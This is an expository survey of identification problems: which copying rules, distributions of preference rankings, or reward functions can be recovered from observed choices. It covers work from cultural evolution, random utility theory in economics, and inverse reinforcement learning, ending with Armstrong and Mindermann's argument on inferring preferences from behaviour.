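Incomplete data can make random copying look more plausible than it is. Kandler and Crema describe a study of first names in South Australia in which the complete records did not fit random copying, but the data did fit once the researchers removed names that occurred fewer than five times. Many studies use only lists of the most popular names, so they could miss evidence against random copying.

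Many tests also assume equilibrium, meaning that the population size, innovation rate and copying rule have stayed constant long enough for measures such as diversity to settle down. In a population of N items with innovation rate μ, random copying then makes the probability that two randomly chosen items differ approximately

2Nμ / (1 + 2Nμ)

Diversity is 5/6, or 83%, with 500 items and an innovation rate of 0.5%. It is the same with 5,000 items and a rate of 0.05%, so we can't infer either number from diversity alone.

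If the population shrinks from 1,000 items to 500 and the innovation rate stays at 0.5%, expected diversity gradually falls from 91% to 83%. An archaeologist who measured diversity during this decline could wrongly reject random copying. In one of Kandler and Crema's simulations, individuals briefly favoured rare variants and then resumed random copying. Diversity took several hundred steps to return to its usual level. Crema and colleagues therefore recommend testing for equilibrium instead of assuming it.

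### Evidence that separates copying rules

More detailed records, such as the ages of the people who use each variant, can distinguish some copying rules that popularity alone can't. In Kandler and colleagues' simulations, copying people of the same age and copying anyone produced almost the same overall diversity. But each age group was much less diverse than the whole population when people copied only their own age group, and about as diverse when they copied anyone.

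Records of what each individual saw before choosing are better still. Suppose a monkey watches three others open a fruit one way and a fourth get more food by opening it another way. A random copier would use the majority's method 75% of the time, a conformist that follows the majority of three random observations would use it 84% of the time, and a monkey that copies the most successful method would never use it. A few choices would be enough to recognise the last rule, but distinguishing the other two would take about 150 (for a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference).

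Real animals also learn from their own experience, so researchers model both kinds of learning together. In *experience-weighted attraction* models, each option has an attraction that changes after the individual tries it:

new attraction = (1 − φ) × old attraction + φ × latest reward

Here φ is the weight on recent experience. To predict the next choice, the model combines these attractions with social information, such as how many others chose each option or how well they did. Researchers can then compare how well different copying rules predict each individual's whole sequence of choices. *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments* (2020) used this approach in an experiment with people.

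Similar research on wild primates has identified specific rules. *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions* (2017) reports that animals copied techniques that brought higher rewards. *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* (2021) found that both reward and the rank of the animal being watched mattered. Group patterns would have been much weaker evidence, since they may not even show that animals copy techniques. *The method of exclusion (still) cannot identify specific mechanisms of cultural inheritance* (2022) reproduced the main features of wild apes' cultural differences in a simulation whose agents could not copy any technique they were unable to invent themselves.

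Researchers can control what people see in laboratory experiments, and some experiments have found participants who follow the majority more than its size would predict. But Acerbi and colleagues point out that participants usually saw everyone's choices on a screen, without effort and with little other information. When children could also see that a minority knew more or had chosen a better option, they did not follow the majority. The experiments therefore show that people can be conformist, but not how often they are in ordinary life.

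Barrett (2018), in *Equifinality in empirical studies of cultural transmission*, points out that experiments also have equifinality, meaning that different copying rules can produce the same results. Barrett recommends analysing simulated data to check whether a planned study could distinguish the rules of interest. Deffner and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging theory and data*, build such checks into a general procedure. They consider long-term records of individuals ideal, and use approximate Bayesian computation when researchers have only a snapshot.

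Barrett also argues that equifinality is not always a problem if the rules that fit still help to predict cultural change. But their predictions may differ once conditions change, as the predictions for wealth did after a crash. Suppose most birds in a population slide a door left, and researchers replace most of them with birds that slide it right. The population should settle on sliding it right if the birds are conformists, but should eventually return to sliding it left if all the birds prefer the left.

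Smaller movements between populations have already given some evidence of this kind. Great tits that moved to a sub-population with a different technique tended to adopt the local one. A fixed preference for one side would not explain this, but random copying could, because a newcomer that copies at random will usually learn the technique most local birds use.

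## Recovering a distribution of preferences from choice frequencies

A great tit that slides a door left may be a conformist, or it may prefer the left. If we assume that no one copies and everyone chooses what they like best, how much can we infer from their choices about the mix of tastes in the population?

Economists usually approach this with the random utility model, which Block and Marschak (1959) set out in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*. Each person has a ranking of the options, without ties, and picks the highest-ranked option on any menu. A strategy is now a ranking, and the strategy mix is the share of the population with each ranking. The fraction of people who choose option x from menu A is then

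P(x, A) = total share of the rankings that put x above everything else in A

The observer knows this fraction for every option on every menu, but cannot link one person's choices across menus. In the equation p = Mπ, M now has a row for each option on each menu and a column for each ranking. Every entry is a known 0 or 1, so the matching conditions for types with unknown choice probabilities are unnecessary.

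### Two populations that make the same choices

Peter Fishburn published the standard example of non-identifiability in 1998. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, present it using an apple, a banana, cherries and a dragonfruit. We write a ranking as a string of initials, so abcd means apple first and dragonfruit last.

In Population 1, half the people have the ranking abcd and half have badc. In Population 2, half have abdc and half have bacd. The two populations have no ranking in common, but they make the same choices from all 11 menus with at least two fruits:

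| Menus | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ab, abc, abd, abcd | Half choose a, half b | Half choose a, half b |
| ac, ad, acd | Everyone chooses a | Everyone chooses a |
| bc, bd, bcd | Everyone chooses b | Everyone chooses b |
| cd | Half choose c, half d | Half choose c, half d |

Everyone in both populations likes apples and bananas better than the other two fruits. How a person ranks cherries and dragonfruit therefore affects their choice only when the menu has neither apples nor bananas, so no single choice depends on both rankings. The observer learns that half the people prefer apples to bananas and half prefer cherries to dragonfruit, but not whether these are the same people. The share who have both preferences could be anything from 0 to 50%.

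### When some mix of rankings fits

Before asking whether a mix is unique, an analyst should check that at least one mix fits. Suppose 40% of people choose a from the menu {a, b}, but 50% choose it when the menu also includes c. No mix of rankings can produce this, because adding a new option can't make an existing one anyone's favourite if it wasn't already.

Block and Marschak turned this idea into a general test. Let q(x, A) be the share of people who rank x above everything else in A but below everything outside A. Anyone who chooses x from A would also choose it from some larger menus, up to the one that contains x and everything they like less. Sorting people by that largest menu gives

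q(x, A) = P(x, A) − Σ q(x, B)

where the sum runs over all the menus B that contain A and at least one more option. In the example above, q(a, ab) = 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is impossible for a share. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that some mix of rankings fits the data if and only if none of these numbers is negative.

The test is simpler for three options when people choose only from pairs. Suppose 70% prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c and 70% prefer c to a. Any ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences, so the percentages can't add up to more than 200%, and here they add up to 210%. If each were 60%, a mix of rankings could produce them, even though the majority's preferences would still form a cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that such limits, called "triangle inequalities", are essentially the Block–Marschak test for pairs.

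The Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference extends the same reasoning to any list of menus and choices from them. The fractions of people who make each listed choice can't add up to more than the largest number of those choices that a single ranking could make. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye 2018) proves in one paragraph that some mix of rankings fits any data that satisfy the axiom.

The choices in Fishburn's example pass all these tests, yet more than one mix fits them. Falmagne's theorem also shows that two mixes are observationally equivalent exactly when they have the same values of q, so the choices reveal only the values of q.

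Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, explains the remaining ambiguity with a diagram. It can be read as if everyone starts with the full menu and crosses off their favourite option, then their next favourite, and so on. Each value of q is the share of people who take a particular step. In Fishburn's example, everyone reaches the menu cd, half by crossing off a and then b, and half by crossing off b and then a. Half then cross off c and half cross off d. We know these shares, but not how many of the people who crossed off a first go on to cross off c rather than d.

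Caradonna and Turansick prove that all the ambiguity in the model comes from swaps of this kind. Two people who have the same set of favourites, in different orders, can swap the rest of their rankings without affecting the choice frequencies. A series of these swaps can turn any mix into any other that fits the same data. For example, a population split equally between abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe makes the same choices as one split equally between abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef, and it takes two swaps to turn one into the other.

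### Counting rankings and observations

With n options there are n! possible rankings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and their shares sum to one. A menu of k options supplies k − 1 independent fractions, which makes (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 over all menus. The number of rankings soon outgrows the number of observations:

| Options | Possible rankings | Unknown shares | Independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
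| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 24 | 23 | 17 |
| 5 | 120 | 119 | 49 |

With three options, the choice frequencies always fit only one mix of rankings. People who rank a first, b second and c third are the only ones who choose b from {b, c} but not from {a, b, c}. If 50% choose b from {b, c} and 20% choose it from {a, b, c}, then 30% have this ranking. We can find the shares of the other rankings in the same way.

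With four options, there are six more unknowns than observations, because the top two options can be chosen in six ways, and each allows one undetectable swap like the one in Fishburn's example.

Chambers and Turansick (2025) prove in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that every mix is identifiable only if the candidate set contains at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 rankings of n options, one more than the number of independent observations. That is 18 of the 24 rankings for four options and 50 of the 120 for five. With nine options, the analyst must rule out more than 99.5% of all rankings. Even a set within this limit may not make every mix identifiable, as the four rankings in Fishburn's example show.

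### Restricting the rankings

Chambers and Turansick also give a way to build lists of rankings whose shares can be recovered. The analyst looks for a ranking that is the only one on the list to take a particular step in Turansick's diagram, reads off its share, removes it and repeats with the rest. Suppose the list contains only abcd, badc and abdc. Only badc puts b first, so its share is the fraction who choose b from the full menu. Only abcd puts c above d, so its share is the fraction who choose c when offered just c and d. The remaining share belongs to abdc.

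Applying this method to the choices in Fishburn's example gives 50% abcd and 50% badc, which is Population 1. But the analyst can't tell from the data which list to use, and if the list had been abdc, bacd and abcd, the same method would have given Population 2.

Turansick instead asks which populations are identifiable when the analyst rules out no rankings in advance. A mix is unique if and only if no two of its rankings share a set of top options but order both that set and the remaining options differently. For example, the mix is unique if 60% of people have the ranking abcd and 40% have bacd. Everyone prefers c to d, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how preferences between a and b are related to preferences between c and d.

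An analyst can check this condition after finding any one mix that fits. The check requires no extra assumptions, but a varied population will usually fail it. With four or more options, a population that includes every ranking always fails. Turansick also proves that the data determine which rankings are present only if they also determine each ranking's share.

### Lining people up on one scale

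Tastes may vary in only one respect, such as willingness to take risks. Suppose that a, b, c and d are investments, ordered from safest to riskiest. Everyone prefers a and b to c and d, but 40% prefer b to a and 25% prefer d to c. If people differ only in their willingness to take risks, the 25% who prefer d to c must be among the 40% who prefer b to a.

*Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, 2017) studies populations whose preference rankings are single-crossing. This means the rankings can be arranged in a line so that, for every pair of options, the preference switches from the safer option to the riskier one at most once along the line. At most one single-crossing mix fits any set of choice data.

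The analyst has to know the order of the options, however, and a different order can give a different answer. Another assumption, which Elchin Suleymanov calls branching independence, is that people's order among their top options tells us nothing about how they order the rest. The table applies these assumptions to the investment example:

| Assumption | abcd | abdc | bacd | badc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
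| None | 35–60% | 0–25% | 15–40% | 0–25% |
| Single-crossing, d riskiest | 60% | 0% | 15% | 25% |
| Single-crossing, c riskiest | 35% | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| Branching independence | 45% | 15% | 30% | 10% |

Single-crossing is a strong restriction, allowing a population at most 7 different rankings of four options and 11 of five. But it is partly testable. For example, if some people choose the medium-risk option from three investments, removing the riskiest should not change how many choose the safest.

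Branching independence cannot be tested this way. As *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) explains, any choice data that fit the random utility model also fit exactly one branching-independent mix. The assumption therefore always picks out one mix, but the choices provide no evidence that this mix is the right one.

### Logit models

Applied researchers usually assume a formula for the choice probabilities. In the logit model, each option x has a weight w(x), and the fraction of people who choose x from A is w(x) divided by the total weight of the options in A. These fractions determine the weights, apart from their overall scale.

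Choice frequencies that fit a logit model still don't determine the share of each ranking. If four options have equal weights, the model implies that each of the 24 rankings has a share of 1/24. But for each pair of options, we can take the four rankings with that pair on top and move everyone from two of them to the other two, as in Fishburn's example. That leaves 12 rankings with a share of 1/12 each, and the choice frequencies don't change. Turansick shows that the same problem arises for every logit model with at least four options.

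The logit model also makes some implausible predictions. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The model predicts that a third will now drive, although no driver has a reason to switch.

The random-coefficients logit model is more flexible because it lets the importance of characteristics such as price and quality vary from person to person. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) prove that the distribution of these tastes can be identified without assuming anything about its shape, even if the products' characteristics vary only slightly.

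To see how such variation can reveal a link between tastes, suppose a person buys a product with probability

Λ(k + us + vt)

where Λ is the logistic function, s is a discount, t is an improvement in quality, and u and v measure how much the person cares about each. If k is the same for everyone, the share who buy before any change reveals it. The rate at which the effect of a small discount changes as quality improves is Λ″(k) times the average of uv. Unless exactly half the population was buying at the start, which would make Λ″(k) zero, we can therefore learn whether people who care about price also tend to care about quality.

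This works only if the logit formula correctly describes the rest of people's behaviour. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) examines how well such models can match choices that the random utility model allows. The models can fail badly when one product's characteristics are an average of others'. If laptop b is halfway between a and c in price and speed, a model based only on price and speed implies that at most a third of people choose b from the three, however much tastes vary, but in reality most people might choose b because they like a compromise.

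### Choices that reveal the link directly

A richer set of options can separate Fishburn's two populations without a formula. Suppose people choose among three lotteries, each giving an even chance of one of two fruits:

- a banana or a dragonfruit
- an apple or a dragonfruit
- a banana or cherries

Someone who prefers apples to bananas would rather have the apple–dragonfruit lottery than the banana–dragonfruit one. Someone who prefers cherries to dragonfruit would rather have the banana–cherries lottery. So only people who prefer both bananas to apples and dragonfruit to cherries choose the banana–dragonfruit lottery. They make up half of Population 1, and Population 2 has none.

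This reasoning assumes expected utility, which implies that improving one prize always makes a lottery better. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 2006 that the mix of preferences over lotteries is identifiable if everyone follows expected utility. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that the mix is generally not unique when people depart from expected utility, although it is unique under some weaker theories with extra restrictions.

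Panel data can also reveal the link. If we see the same people choose once from ab and once from cd, and their tastes don't change in between, we can count how many choose both a and c.

### When the observer doesn't know the menu

So far, the observer has known which options each person was choosing from. In practice, the observer may not know that a shop had run out of something or that a customer hadn't noticed it. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) reports that researchers most often deal with this by assuming that everyone considers all the available options, or a known subset of them.

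The inferred preferences can depend heavily on what we assume about which options people considered. Suppose 70% of people choose a, 25% choose b and 5% choose c. If everyone considered all three, exactly 5% like c best. If we know only that everyone considered at least two, c could be everyone's favourite, if 95% of people didn't notice it. It could also be nobody's favourite, if the 5% who chose it overlooked something they liked better.

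The data still rule out some mixes. People who consider two of the three options never choose their least favourite of the three, so anyone who ranks a last must have chosen b or c. At most 30% of people can therefore rank a last.

In *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, Epstein and Patel (2024) extend this reasoning to find the whole identified set. They show that almost any choice data can fit if the analyst knows nothing about the menus, so they also allow for partial knowledge. For example, suppose at least 90% of the people with each ranking considered all three options. Then at least 90% of those whose favourite is c chose it, so they make up at most 5/0.9, or about 5.6%, of the population.

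That bound assumes that inattention is limited within every group. If we know only that 90% of the whole population considered everything, the inattentive 10% could all be people who like c best, and the upper limit rises to 15%.

Changing the price of one option can help separate taste from attention. If people know about c but dislike it, a large enough discount should persuade them to choose it. If 95% haven't noticed c, at most 5% will choose it even if it is free, provided the discount itself doesn't draw attention. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) proves that this kind of option-specific variation can identify both preferences and attention, sometimes even when the two are related.

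### When the ambiguity matters

An observer who has seen choices from every menu can predict future choices from the same menus without knowing which mix of preferences is true. The observer can also work out how many people would lose from a single change of menu. A person loses if their favourite among all the old and new options is no longer available, so the observer only needs to know how often people choose each option from the combined menu.

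The ambiguity matters when we need to know whether the same people lose from several changes. Suppose a canteen that gave everyone an apple on Mondays and cherries on Tuesdays switches to a banana on Mondays and dragonfruit on Tuesdays. In both of Fishburn's populations, each change makes half the people worse off. But in Population 1 the same half loses on both days and the other half gains on both, whereas in Population 2 everyone loses on one day and gains on the other.

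Forecasts can also depend on how tastes are linked. For example, a grocer might know that a customer prefers apples to bananas and want to recommend either cherries or dragonfruit. Such a customer always prefers cherries in Population 1 and always prefers dragonfruit in Population 2.

In other cases, the identified set is narrow enough to be useful. If 80% of customers prefer apples to bananas and 70% prefer cherries to dragonfruit, between 50% and 70% must have both preferences. Recommending cherries over dragonfruit to the customers who prefer apples would therefore be right for at least 62.5% of them. Bhattacharya (2025), in *Integrability and identification in multinomial choice models*, proposes using bounds for larger questions too, such as how a tax, a subsidy or a new product would affect demand and welfare.

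## Recovering one agent's preferences when its way of deciding is unknown

The random utility model allows tastes to differ but assumes that everyone picks their favourite option. Without that assumption, even an observer who knows an agent's strategy exactly may be unable to infer what the agent wants. Behaviour depends on the agent's aims, its beliefs and how it turns them into decisions, and different combinations of the three can lead to the same behaviour.

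### What consistent choices reveal

Economists have traditionally assumed that the agent decides perfectly. In the 1930s and 1940s, Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference, in which a shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another must like the first at least as much.

Suppose tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2, and a shopper spends 6 on four packets of tea and one of coffee. The prices are then reversed, and the shopper spends 6 on one packet of tea and four of coffee. These choices are consistent, because each basket would have cost 9 when the shopper bought the other. If the shopper had swapped the two baskets, they would have spent 9 each time while the other basket cost only 6. Someone who has stable preferences and always wants more would not make those choices.

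Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of purchases contains no contradictions of this kind, including longer cycles, it fits some utility function in which more is better. Usually it fits many. The consistent purchases above fit a shopper who maximises √t + √c, where t and c are the quantities of tea and coffee, but also one who maximises the smaller of t + 2c and 2t + c. The first shopper prefers four packets of tea and one of coffee to eight packets of tea, while the second has the opposite preference. We can't tell from the purchases which preference is right, because eight packets of tea always cost more than the shopper spent.

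Afriat's theorem needs the condition that more is better. Without it, any purchases at all would fit a shopper who is indifferent between everything.

### Separating preferences from expectations

When people don't know what their choices will lead to, their choices also depend on what they expect. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers a person's utility by 1. Someone who carries one may think rain has a 20% chance and getting wet would lower their utility by 10. Or they may think rain has an 80% chance and getting wet would lower it by 2.5. Either way, they expect to lose 2 on average by leaving the umbrella at home, so they carry it. If a reliable forecast then puts the chance of rain at 20%, someone of the first kind still carries the umbrella, and someone of the second kind leaves it at home.

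Manski has long argued that choice data alone cannot separate preferences from expectations, and that researchers should ask people what probabilities they have in mind. The usual alternative is to assume that people's beliefs match the true frequencies. This makes preferences easier to infer, but if the beliefs are wrong, the analyst will infer the wrong preferences. For example, someone who stays home because they overestimate the chance of rain will appear to dislike rain more than they do.

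*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers AI systems whose world model is unknown. It works out which actions a system might take under changed conditions, given all the world models that fit its past behaviour, without trying to find the right one.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The agent moves between states, and its policy, this field's term for a strategy, gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor determines how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones.

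The method is useful when people can demonstrate a task more easily than they can describe what makes a performance good. Google Maps used it to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say they believe this is the method's largest published real-world application. They also show that its mathematics is nearly the same as that of economists' dynamic discrete choice models.

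Ng and Russell noted that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly, but the data can't rule them out. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a more useful reward, but the agent's true reward may not be the one with the widest margin.

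### All the rewards that fit one policy

An agent that sometimes takes a worse action reveals more than one that never does, because the frequency of the worse action shows how much worse it is. The standard model uses the logit formula. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, γ the discount factor, and v(s) the value of being in state s, including future rewards. If s′ is the next state, the agent takes action a with probability

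P(a|s) = exp{[r(s, a) + γE v(s′) − v(s)]/λ}

where E is the average over possible next states and λ measures how random the agent's choices are. If λ = 1 and one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, including its effect on the future, the agent takes it 73% of the time.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, rearrange this formula to find every reward that fits:

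r(s, a) = λ log P(a|s) + v(s) − γE v(s′)

For any values v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy with those values. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. Because the probabilities in each state sum to one, the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n numbers free.

Take a street vendor who works in the square or at the station and books the next day's place each evening. Wherever the vendor is, they book the square 73% of the time. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. If being in the square is worth 2 more than being at the station, we can set v to 2 and 0. The formula then gives, for a vendor now in the square,

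r(square, book square) = log 0.73 + 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.69

r(square, book station) = log 0.27 + 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.69

For a vendor at the station, both rewards are −1.31. Adding 1.31 to every reward doesn't change behaviour, so we can describe this vendor as gaining 2 from every day in the square and nothing from a day at the station.

If the two places have equal value, the formula instead gives a vendor who gains 1 from the act of booking the square. If being in the square is worth 2 less, the vendor gains 2 from booking a move to the square and loses 2 from booking a move away. All three behave identically, for as long as we care to watch, but they would react differently to change:

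| What the vendor values | Books the square, γ = 0.5 | Books the square, γ = 0.9 | Books the square if the city ignores bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for each day in the square | 73% | 86% | 50% |
| 1 for each booking of the square | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 for booking a move there, −2 for booking a move away | 73% | 55% | 88% |

In the last column, the city allocates places at random, and the vendor knows this, so a vendor who cares only about where they work has no reason to prefer either booking.

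*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity remains however rich the data are, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general states and actions, including continuous ones. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers assumptions about the structure of the reward, such as sparsity (most rewards are zero). Sparsity alone would not help recover the vendor's rewards, because two of the four are zero in every row of the table.

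The formula also leaves open why the vendor's choices vary. According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually assume that people always choose what is best for them, and that their choices vary for reasons the observer can't fully see. In machine learning, the same formula describes an agent that gets extra reward for being unpredictable. Another derivation assumes that finding out which option is best takes effort. A booking at the station could therefore be the best choice for that day, deliberate variety or a mistake.

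### Watching the agent under other conditions

Based on the table, one possible remedy is to observe the same vendor under changed conditions, or another vendor with the same aims but different patience. Cao and colleagues prove that two such policies often determine the reward, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

Let w and w̃ be possible errors in the values we assign to states under the two sets of conditions, with γ and γ̃ the discount factors. Both sets of values must imply the same reward, so the errors go undetected if, for every state and action,

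w(s) − γE w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ w̃(s′)

where E and Ẽ average over the next state under each set of conditions. These are nk equations in 2n unknowns. Constant errors always satisfy them, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if nothing else does. In matrix terms, the rank must be 2n − 1, one less than the number of unknowns.

For the vendor, that means a rank of 3. If the square is place 1 and the station is place 2, comparing the two bookings from the same place gives γ(w₁ − w₂) = γ̃(w̃₁ − w̃₂). Comparing the same booking from different places gives w₁ − w₂ = w̃₁ − w̃₂. If γ and γ̃ differ, both equations hold only when w₁ − w₂ and w̃₁ − w̃₂ are zero, so a second discount factor is enough.

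The agent's actions have to affect what happens next in at least one of the settings. If the city always ignored bookings, they would not affect the future under either discount factor, and we could never learn whether the vendor prefers working in the square.

Even when the rank is high enough, the difference between the settings may be too small to be useful. If γ rises only from 0.5 to 0.55, the vendor who values days in the square books it 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the vendor who values the booking itself. Cao and colleagues tried a much larger difference in a simulation with ten states and five actions. With one policy, which had a discount factor of 0.95, they found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. When they added a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with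 small numerical errors.

This assumes that we know how patient each agent is. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share a reward but have unknown discount factors, and note that more rewards fit the experts' behavior when these factors are unknown. Suppose two vendors care only about where they work, and one books the square 73% of the time and the other 86%. Their bookings fit a value of 2 for a day in the square with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, but also a value of 2.5 with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.72. We can infer that the second vendor's discount factor is 1.8 times the first's, but not what either factor is.

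A known deadline can also help. On the evening before retiring, the vendor has no future bookings to consider, so the choice reflects only the immediate reward. The last column of the table shows the resulting frequencies. Cao and colleagues give a rank condition for this case too, but it requires the reward to stay the same until the end.

Finally, we could assume that rewards depend only on the state, in which case only the vendor who values days in the square fits. We can partly test this assumption, since it implies that the vendor books the square equally often from either place. But the other two vendors also pass this test, so passing it doesn't prove the assumption.

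### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

So far, we have assumed that the agent's way of deciding is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that if it is unknown, then no amount of behaviour can reveal the reward. They call the agent's way of deciding its planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The argument has five premises:

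1. The observer has only the agent's behaviour to go on, but knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.
2. The behaviour comes from a planner and a reward, and the observer rules out no planner in advance.
3. Among the pairs that fit, the observer prefers the simplest, meaning the pair that the shortest computer program can describe.
4. The programming language needs only short programs for basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward.
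5. The true planner and reward take much more information to describe than the behaviour does.

The first two premises already imply that the observed behaviour cannot rule out any reward, because a planner could ignore the reward and still produce that behaviour. An assistant that tries to serve the agent therefore has no guarantee of doing well. Whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward.

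More environments don't help either. The vendor who gains 2 from each day in the square favours the better option. A second vendor, who loses 2 from each day there and favours the worse option equally strongly, would match the first in every column of the table. More generally, a perfect maximiser of a reward R behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R.

People would normally reject the double as absurdly complicated, which is why the argument needs premises about simplicity. But turning one vendor into the other takes only two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward. Three other pairs are simple too:

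- a planner that always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed

Applying the true planner to the true reward produces the behaviour, so a program for the behaviour needs to be at most slightly longer than a program for the true pair. A few more lines turn the program for the behaviour into a program for any of the three pairs above. So none of the three can be much more complicated than the true pair, and the fifth premise implies that they are simpler.

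### Testing the premises

The fifth premise is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. They point out that a full description of human irrationality would be very detailed. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. So separating errors from preferences seems to require information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

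That is plausible but not conclusive. If the human brain does contain something like a separate planner and reward, the shortest description of human behaviour might include them, and the true pair would then be about as simple as the three strange ones. A small difference in length could decide between them, since each extra bit usually halves a description's prior probability. The formal results show that simplicity can't be relied on to identify the true pair, but the claim that it favours a different one depends on the conjecture.

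The choice of programming language matters for the same reason. In a language with human psychology built in, the true pair could be very short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and exclude such languages as unreasonable. A language designer who built in what we know about psychology, as a critic might propose, would be supplying the answer, and the preference for simplicity would contribute little. Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem either, because the strange pairs can also run quickly.

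The weakest premise in practice is that any planner is possible. People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about how others think. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and call the shared assumptions normative, because they include judgements about what counts as a mistake. They conclude that observation can't supply these assumptions, but they don't claim that inferring preferences is hopeless.

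A weak assumption about how people decide may not be enough to recover their preferences. If we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the vendor's double, but not someone who wants to do exactly what they do, including paying more for chocolate when their social security number ends in high digits. To call that a mistake, we have to assume that the digits don't matter to them.

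A strong assumption about how someone decides can be wrong, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies which such errors do no harm. According to the summary of its results in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a wrong model almost always leads to a wrong reward. The logit model, for example, identifies the best actions only if the person takes them more often than any others. Under this model, someone who wants to go to bed at eleven but stays up later on 60% of nights would seem to prefer staying up. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite a proof that when actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

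People who are still learning pose a similar problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a no-regret learner, whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed policy. In general, an observer can infer from its behaviour only which action it prefers in each state. Assuming logit choice lets the observer infer much more, but a perfect logit chooser must know the exact value of every action, and someone still learning doesn't know this.

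### Evidence beyond behaviour and models of error

The premise that the observer has only behaviour to go on can also be challenged. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but in this case, combined with different beliefs, they lead to the same call.

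If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But this works only if we know what the program's variables represent, which is much harder to know for a human brain. We could also ask Alice, but her answer is also behaviour, so we would have to assume that she is honest and understands her own motives.

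Researchers can also give people tasks with known goals, learn what mistakes they make, and use this to interpret their behaviour when the goals are unknown. Shah and co-authors did this in 2019 by training a neural network to predict behaviour from rewards, then searching for the reward that best explained new behaviour. They also developed a version without known rewards, which started by assuming that people are close to rational and then adjusted that assumption.

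Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict the reward directly, without a model of how people decide. The network scored close to the maximum on Shah and co-authors' test. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred goals even from very poor demonstrations, as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. This is a practical answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, but it depends on two assumptions. The people in the training data must have had the goals the researchers recorded, and the people the network later observes must show their goals in the same way as those in the training data. For example, someone who plans badly in a driving test might plan differently when choosing a career.

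Other recent methods make progress by fixing some of the unknowns:

| | Takes as known | Infers |
|---|---|---|
| *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* | The reward | What the agent pays attention to |
| *More Than Irrational* | How the environment works | The limits of the agent's memory and its current beliefs |
| *Supervised Reward Inference* | Rewards in the training tasks | Rewards in new tasks |

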